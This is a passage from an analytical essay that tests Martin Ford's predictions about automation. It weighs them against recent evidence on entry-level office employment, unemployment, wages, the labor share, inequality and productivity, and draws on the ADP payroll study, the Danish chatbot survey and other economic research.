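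The researchers also used data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude to distinguish occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work alongside it. Only greater use of AI to take over tasks predicted falling employment for the youngest workers. Their employment grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations one standard deviation higher on this kind of use. This is probably the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason a general slump in office hiring would follow that pattern.

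Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured a causal effect, and there are several other candidates:

- **Interest rates.** The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. Allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to rates leaves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths almost unchanged, at 17.8 percentage points instead of 17.9. The sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect on offices. But the gap also kept widening after rates had peaked and come down.
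- **Earlier overhiring.** Exposed jobs for young people boomed during the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on other jobs by mid-2020. They have since lost about 30. The first 13 merely undid the boom, and the other 17 took them below their position before the pandemic. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference.
- **Offshoring and remote work.** The same pattern appears in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller or receptionist, which are also hard to send abroad. A rival study by Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job postings, found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent AI effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to follow its method with the payroll data and still found a link with AI, so the disagreement may come from the data.

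Education is harder to rule out as an alternative to the AI explanation. When the researchers adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap halves to about 9 points and is only marginally significant. They suggest that this adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. But something else may be hurting graduates, such as the disruption of their schooling in the pandemic. Ford's forecast that graduates would struggle holds up either way, but his reason for it holds up only if AI is the cause.

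The gap is also much smaller in national data. It was about 2 points between 2022 and 2024 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 in the payroll sample. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, both above 20 points. They differ in education, health care and government, where the survey shows exposed young workers doing better than others. The effect may therefore be real but mostly confined to the office industries that Ford wrote about.

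### Denmark, the national job mix and the missing jobs

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had no detectable effect on workers' earnings or hours. They surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI about their chatbot use, then linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. Workers reported saving about 3 percent of their time. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects on earnings or hours of more than about 2 percent.

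In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), the Budget Lab at Yale compared how quickly the mix of occupations in the United States changed after ChatGPT's release with how quickly it changed in the early years of office computers and the internet. The mix was changing only slightly faster than in those earlier periods, and the faster change had begun before ChatGPT.

Both results are hard to reconcile with rapid displacement of office workers in general. They fit the payroll study better, because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of its sample. A large fall in their hiring would barely change the average for all ages or the overall mix of jobs.

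*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, published in November 2026 by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and the organization RAISE US, finds a larger effect. Irwin and Brown (2026) explain in *1m+ missing jobs* that it extends the 2005–2019 trend in white-collar employment to the present. On that trend there would be about 33.4 million jobs, but there are about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Less than half of the shortfall is therefore jobs lost since 2023, and the rest depends on assuming that white-collar employment would have kept growing at its old rate.

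The report also finds that the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021 to 2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but almost unchanged across the whole economy. Its researchers accept that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the missing employment. In February, Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) had likewise listed overhiring and streamlining alongside AI, and noted that finance, information and professional services were producing more with fewer people. Ford's theory predicts this pattern, but ordinary cost-cutting would also produce it.

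### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

In the excerpt from his 2026 edition, Ford quotes Jim Farley, head of the Ford Motor Company, who expects AI to replace half of all American white-collar workers. Employers have so far cut less than they expected. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work*, compare two rounds of a McKinsey survey. In the first, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In the second, 14 percent said it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change.

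Companies' statements about their own layoffs are weak evidence of AI's effect on jobs. A firm that hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to blame AI when explaining layoffs to investors, and a firm that uses AI instead of filling vacancies has no layoffs to announce. Unemployment claims don't depend on employers' explanations. Hyman and colleagues (2026), cited in the payroll study, found suggestive evidence in California claims that college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI were being laid off at higher rates. This may not contradict the falling separation rates at ADP's clients, since a drop in resignations could hide a rise in layoffs.

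### Who, when and by what technology

Ford was right that a degree would not protect people from automation, and he saw earlier than most that office work might be automated before truck driving. But he expected automation to be "top heavy", starting with well-paid professionals. In the payroll data, the job losses are among beginners, while older workers in the same occupations keep their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can get from books and complements knowledge they get from experience. Ford's 2015 test, whether someone could learn the job from a record of past work, also points to beginners, because employers often give them routine, well-documented tasks.

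The evidence on Ford's timing is mixed. The gap for young workers opened after 2022, which is within the 2019–2029 window in his first book. In 2015, however, he thought the effect on graduates might already be visible, because their wages had fallen for a decade and up to half of them were in jobs that did not need a degree. According to Allwork.Space, the underemployed share was still only a little more than half in 2025. Because that share changed so little over ten years, it is poor evidence of a new technology's effect, in 2015 or now.

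Ford was least accurate about the technology. In 2009 he took the chess computer as his model, which wins by searching through millions of moves, and imagined a legal program that would search every known argument since Cicero in the same way. He also mentioned neural networks, but mainly for recognizing images. In 2015 he expected algorithms to learn from the records that employers keep of each job. The systems that now worry office workers learned mostly from enormous amounts of general text, and one model can do parts of many jobs.

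Ford warned in 2015 that information technology would affect every industry at once, leaving displaced workers with nowhere to find new jobs. That has not happened yet for young Americans. Among 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample, the decline in exposed occupations reduced total employment by about 6 percentage points. Growth in less exposed occupations offset most of that loss, so the total fell by only 1.9 percent.

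## Unemployment, wages and inequality in the national statistics

Ford's forecasts about particular occupations supported a larger claim that automation would leave the whole economy short of jobs and eventually of customers. In 2009 he described how this would show up in national statistics. A new kind of long-term unemployment would first hit groups that already had trouble finding work, such as teenagers and unskilled workers. It would then spread to graduates and older workers until it reached nearly every level of education and income. Consumer spending would stay weak, and new industries would hire few people.

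Ford wrote in his 2015 book that a typical worker earned about 13 percent less in 2013 than in 1973 after inflation, although productivity had risen 107 percent. He thought the labor share was in "continuing free fall" and that inequality might be accelerating.

In his 2021 book, Ford expected the pandemic to make things worse. He argued that companies have a history of cutting workers in downturns and then automating to avoid rehiring them, according to *The artificial intelligence storm is upon us*, a review by an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics (Garbarino, 2022).

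Ford's unemployment forecast has failed so far, and pay has recovered from the low point he described. His claims about the labor share and wealth have held up better.

### Unemployment

| Measure | 2000 | 2010 | 2019 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.0% | 9.6% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job | 81.5% | 75.1% | 80.0% | 80.7% |
| People jobless for 27 weeks or more, as a share of the labor force | 0.5% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
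| Share of everyone aged 16 or over who has a job or is looking for one | 67.1% | 64.7% | 63.1% | 61.8% |

The first three columns are annual averages. By the first two measures, the job market of late 2026 looks much like that of 2000, when hardly anyone worried about automation. Ford published his first book when unemployment was peaking at about 10 percent, and much of what he saw as a trend in 2015 was the long aftermath of the recession.

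The fall in the last row is mostly due to aging. Ford knew that retirement explained part of it, so he also looked at people aged 25 to 54, whose participation had dropped from about 84.5 percent in 2000 to just over 81 percent in 2013. It was back to about 84 percent by 2024. The share of that age group with a job reached 80.9 percent in late summer 2024 and has changed little since, according to *Employment-Population Ratio* (2025), a data series from FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database.

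Job creation recovered too. Ford pointed out that the country had added no jobs in the 2000s, though it needed about a million a year to keep up with population growth, and concluded that ten million were missing. Employers added about 22 million in the next decade, which brought the total for the two decades to roughly the 20 million required by Ford's estimate. They have since added about seven million more, bringing the total number of jobs to around 159 million.

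Unemployment has not spread across levels of education either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) puts the October rate at 2.6 percent for college graduates aged 25 and over and 5.8 percent for people who did not finish high school. The rate for those without a high school diploma was 4.3 percent a month earlier, so small differences between groups mean little. Difficulties among the youngest office workers barely affect the graduate rate because most graduates are much older.

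Long-term joblessness is the least reassuring measure. In November 2026 about 1.9 million people, or 28 percent of the unemployed, had been out of work for 27 weeks or more, according to *Welcome to the new zero* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That share is well below the 45 percent Ford reported for 2010, but it was only about a fifth in 2019. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, thinks the recent rise in the share is misleading. Unemployment has fallen over the past year almost entirely among people out of work for 14 weeks or less, which raises the long-term share even if the number of long-term unemployed stays the same. This explains the past year's rise, but there are still substantially more long-term unemployed people than before the pandemic.

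### The pandemic and the shortage of workers

The pandemic was a good test of Ford's theory of recessions. In 2015 he cited research by Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu, who found that 92 percent of job losses in mid-range occupations had come within a year of a recession. On his account, employers let people go because sales were down, then discovered they could manage without them, so each recovery took longer than the one before. After 2007, employment took six and a half years to regain its old level.

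American employers cut about 22 million jobs in March and April 2020, more than twice as many as in the previous recession. If Ford was right, many of those jobs should have stayed lost for years. Total employment recovered in about two and a half years.

In 2015 Ford doubted the common prediction that retiring baby boomers would leave employers short of workers and cancel out the effects of automation. By March 2022 employers had about 12 million vacancies, roughly two for every unemployed person. Unemployment then stayed below 4 percent for 27 months in a row, the longest such run since the late 1960s, according to Advisor Perspectives' *U.S. Workforce Recovery Analysis*.

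Early retirement, low immigration and several trillion dollars in government payments to households and businesses all contributed to the labor shortage. The payments to households were in line with Ford's long-standing recommendation to give consumers an income. But if supporting demand was enough to bring the jobs back, weak demand probably contributed more than machines to the earlier jobless recoveries. The shortage also gave restaurants, shops and warehouses their best reason in decades to buy robots. Most raised pay instead, which suggests that the machines weren't good enough or cheap enough.

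Today's low unemployment is weaker evidence against Ford than the unemployment rates of 2022. Ford estimated that the economy needed 75,000 to 150,000 new jobs a month to keep up with population growth. Lichtenberg reports a Dallas Fed estimate that the number needed to hold unemployment steady peaked at about 250,000 in 2023 and then fell, largely because immigration collapsed, to an average slightly below zero in late 2025. Bank of America puts it at about 20,000 now. Employers can therefore add very few jobs without unemployment rising. In November, the unemployment rate fell even though payrolls shrank by 6,000.

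Some of the alarm about people giving up on work comes from how the data are compiled. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the labor force shrank by a million over the year. Berger explains that the bureau adopts new population estimates each January without revising the earlier months, which creates a false drop. On a consistent series, the labor force grew by 337,000.

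### Consumer spending and new industries

Consumer spending has not been weak. After inflation, Americans spent roughly half as much again in 2025 as in 2009.

Ford was more accurate about new industries. As he expected, the industries that grew around computing have not become mass employers. The information sector, which includes software publishing and many internet companies, lost about 33,000 jobs between August and October 2026. But older, labor-intensive industries have continued to hire. In the year before October 2026, health care added 31,000 jobs a month, while the whole economy added 48,000. In 2015, Ford named health care as one of two sectors that had resisted technological disruption.

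The AI boom also creates jobs making equipment for AI. Rainey links November's gain of 13,000 manufacturing jobs to investment in AI. In 2009 Ford dismissed work installing solar panels and wind turbines as "one-time infrastructure jobs", and jobs building data centers may also end once companies have built enough of them.

### Wages

Ford's figure for the typical worker came from the government's series on production and nonsupervisory employees, who make up about four-fifths of private-sector workers. In 2013 dollars, their average weekly pay was $767 in 1973 and $664 in 2013. In October 2026 they earned $32.75 an hour for 33.8 hours, or about $1,107 a week. Consumer prices have risen by roughly 45 percent since 2013, so that is about $765 in 2013 dollars. After inflation, weekly pay is therefore about 15 percent higher than in 2013 and almost exactly what it was in 1973.

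This is a poor result after half a century of technical progress, but weekly pay exaggerates the problem because the average week in these jobs has shortened from about 37 hours in 1973. Hourly pay fell by only about 5 percent between 1973 and 2013, and it is now about 9 percent above its 1973 level. Shorter hours, partly due to more people working part-time, account for more than half of the fall in weekly pay that Ford reported.

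The choice of price index matters even more over such a long period. The Consumer Price Index overstated inflation in the 1970s, mainly because of how it treated the cost of owning a home. Adjusted with the price index from the national accounts, which the Federal Reserve prefers, hourly pay has risen roughly 30 percent since 1973. These figures all exclude employers' spending on health insurance, which has grown much faster than wages.

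In a footnote, Ford discussed a related problem with how government statisticians adjust for inflation. They adjust wages for the prices of things consumers buy, but they adjust productivity for the prices of everything the economy produces, including business computers, which have become much cheaper. Using the second index for both makes the gap between pay and productivity much smaller. Ford objected that this understates the inflation workers face. He is right about what workers can afford, but a comparison meant to show whether employers are keeping more of what workers produce should use the same index for both.

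The recovery in real pay has stalled for now. Hourly earnings for all private employees rose 3 percent in the year to November 2026, while prices rose 3.7 percent. Real pay would probably be rising if employers were competing hard for scarce workers.

### Low-wage workers after 2020

Ford expected automation to hurt people in low-wage service jobs, but their pay rose faster than anyone else's after 2020. In *The Unexpected Compression*, Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023) measured the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of hourly wages in log points, which are close to percentages for small changes. The gap widened by 28.6 log points between 1979 and 2019, then narrowed by 8.6, nearly a third of that increase, in about three and a half years.

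The economists attribute much of this wage compression to competition for workers. An employer can underpay people who are unlikely to leave. When jobs became plentiful, low pay became a stronger reason to quit, especially for young people without a college education, and many of them moved to better-paying firms. Autor and colleagues estimate that workers who changed jobs account for all of the compression. Pay also rose faster at the bottom in states where the labor market was tighter. The economists suggest that mass layoffs had weakened workers' ties to their old employers, and that government payments gave people savings to live on while they looked for something better.

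Minimum wages were not the main reason the pay gap between low-wage and middle-wage workers narrowed from 2021. Before the pandemic, the gap narrowed only in states with a minimum wage above the federal level. From 2021 it narrowed in the other states too, and slightly faster there.

Arindrajit Dube, one of the three economists, has since updated the figures. In *Inflation inequality meets wage compression*, he reports that real wages near the bottom rose about 15 percent between 2019 and 2024, more than in the previous 40 years combined, while those near the top rose about 7 percent. The gap between them had narrowed by 8.4 percentage points by 2024, but by only 6.2 by 2025. Low-paid people spend more of their income on food, rent and energy, whose prices rose especially fast. Adjusting for this reduces the two figures to 7.1 and 4.8. In *The Wage Compression that Persisted*, Dube concludes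 that most of the gain had survived through November 2025, but he considers it vulnerable if hiring slows.

### The labor share

Ford's remark about a free fall in labor's share of income looked wrong for several years, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure for nonfarm businesses was roughly flat from the early 2010s until the pandemic. It then fell again, reaching 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest figure since the series began in 1947.

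Other measures show a milder decline. Employees' pay and benefits have fallen by only a percentage point or two as a share of all income earned in the country since Ford wrote. The self-employed complicate these measures because a shop owner's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on the shop, and nobody knows the exact split. The bureau has to estimate it, and Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin found in 2013 that about a third of the decline up to then came from its method. Some measures also subtract the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, which isn't income that owners can spend. This cost has grown because software becomes obsolete quickly.

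Ford took his explanation for the falling labor share from Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who found significant declines in 38 of 56 countries and attributed about half of the global decline to cheaper investment goods, especially computers. This explanation works only if firms buy so many more machines when prices fall that their spending on machines rises relative to wages. Many other economists estimate a weaker response, in which case cheaper machines would raise the labor share.

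### Top incomes, wealth and spending

Ford's most striking figure on inequality came from the economist Emmanuel Saez, who calculated that the richest 1 percent received 95 percent of all income growth from 2009 to 2012. The figure depended heavily on the starting date, because top incomes had just crashed along with the stock market. When Saez extended the period to 2015, it fell to 52 percent.

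Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimate that the top 1 percent's share of income before tax rose from about a tenth in 1980 to a fifth by the early 2010s and has stayed near that level since. Gerald Auten and David Splinter put it at only about 14 percent in 2019 and find that after taxes and government benefits it has hardly changed since the 1960s. Both teams start from tax returns, which leave out roughly a third of national income, so they have to estimate who received the rest. Auten and Splinter assign the rich a smaller share of the income that people hide from tax authorities. The Congressional Budget Office's figures fall in between. In its data, taxes and benefits, particularly public health insurance for the poor, reduce inequality a good deal, but inequality is still higher than in 1979.

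These teams disagree about how much inequality rose before Ford's 2015 book. He expected top income shares to keep surging afterward, but neither team finds that they did.

The wealth data fit Ford's forecast better. The Federal Reserve estimates that the top 1 percent owned about 28 percent of household wealth in 2010 and nearly 32 percent in late 2025, the highest share since the data began in 1989. Rising stock prices account for much of the increase, and technology companies have led the market. Ford expected the owners of such companies to gain most, though high stock prices mainly reflect profits investors hope for.

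In 2015 Ford wrote that the top 5 percent of households did nearly 40 percent of the spending. Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics estimated in 2025 that the top 10 percent did about half of it, a record in data going back to 1989. The government's survey of household spending puts their share at under a quarter. Zandi works out spending from data on income, wealth and saving, while the survey relies on what people report buying, and rich households tend to leave out purchases or not take part. The true figure is probably between the two. Spending by the rich has so far been enough to prevent the slump in demand that Ford feared, although a stock market crash would now do more damage to spending.

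### How much of this automation caused

The strongest evidence for Ford's explanation of inequality comes from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022). They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and place of birth, then estimated the share of each group's work that machines had taken over between 1980 and 2016.

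For each industry, the estimate multiplies the share of a group's wages that came from the industry, how concentrated the group was in the industry's routine jobs, and how far automation reduced the industry's labor share. It then adds up the results. Suppose a group earned half its wages in car manufacturing, and its members there were 1.5 times as likely as other car workers to do routine jobs. If automation cut the industry's labor share by 20 percent, the group's displacement from that industry would be 0.5 × 1.5 × 20, or 15 percent.

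Groups with more displacement had much worse wage growth. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that automation explains 50 to 70 percent of the changes in pay between groups over the period. Their estimate leaves out differences within groups, such as the gap between two middle-aged male graduates, and explains little about the top 1 percent. Ford conceded in 2015 that education and skills could not account for the largest fortunes.

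Other researchers give much of the credit to other causes:

- **Trade.** Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated that competition from Chinese imports cost the United States 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011.
- **Unions.** Bruce Western and Jake Rosenfeld found that their decline explained a third of the rise in wage inequality among men from 1973 to 2007, and a fifth among women.
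- **Minimum wages.** Inflation greatly reduced the value of the federal minimum in the 1980s, which hurt the lowest-paid. Autor, Alan Manning and Christopher Smith found a real effect, though a smaller one than earlier studies had.
- **Market power.** Firms with few competitors can charge more, and employers whose workers have few alternatives can pay less. Either could reduce the labor share without any new machine.

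These estimates cover different years and kinds of inequality, so they don't add up to 100 percent. The causes also interact. A factory owner who can automate has more bargaining power with a union, and a weak union is less able to stop the automation.

After 2020, nearly a third of the increase in the wage gap disappeared within four years. This is hard to explain mainly by technology, since machines did not get worse. *The recent compression of US wage inequality (2025)*, a World Inequality Lab working paper, discusses the view that the government's aggressive support for demand acted as a corrective to earlier decades. Acemoglu and Restrepo could still be right about why the gap widened. But if a shortage of workers can reverse so much of the increase, inequality depends on economic policy more than Ford's forecasts allowed.

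### Productivity

If machines were replacing people quickly, each remaining hour of human work would produce much more. Suppose machines took over 40 percent of typical people's jobs in 20 years, the lower of the two figures in Ford's tunnel. Ford counted at least 50 to 60 percent of workers as typical. At 50 percent, machines would do the work of a fifth of all employees (0.4 × 0.5). The same output would need only 80 percent of the hours, so output per hour would be 1.25 times as high (1/0.8). Productivity would grow by about 1.1 percent a year from this replacement alone, or 1.4 percent if the share is 60 percent, on top of gains from better tools and methods.

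Actual productivity growth was a little over 1 percent a year in the 2010s, less than half the rate of the postwar decades that Ford regarded as a golden age for workers. It rose to about 2 percent a year between 2019 and 2025. Displacement at the pace in this example probably did not happen in the 2010s, because it would have accounted for nearly all of that decade's growth and left almost nothing for better tools and methods. It could have happened since 2019, but only if automation caused more than half of the growth.

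Productivity figures can hide some automation because displaced factory workers who move into restaurants, where output per hour is lower, pull down the average. Ford can't use this to explain the slow productivity growth of the 2010s, because he expected displaced workers to find no other jobs, and people without jobs add no hours to the calculation. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offer a better explanation. They argue that firms spend years reorganizing and retraining before they benefit from a major technology, and official statistics miss most of that investment, so measured productivity is too low at first and too high later. On this view, the faster growth since 2019 could be the beginning of the effect. It has coincided with slow hiring and a record low labor share. Ford's theory predicts this combination, which did not occur in the 2010s.
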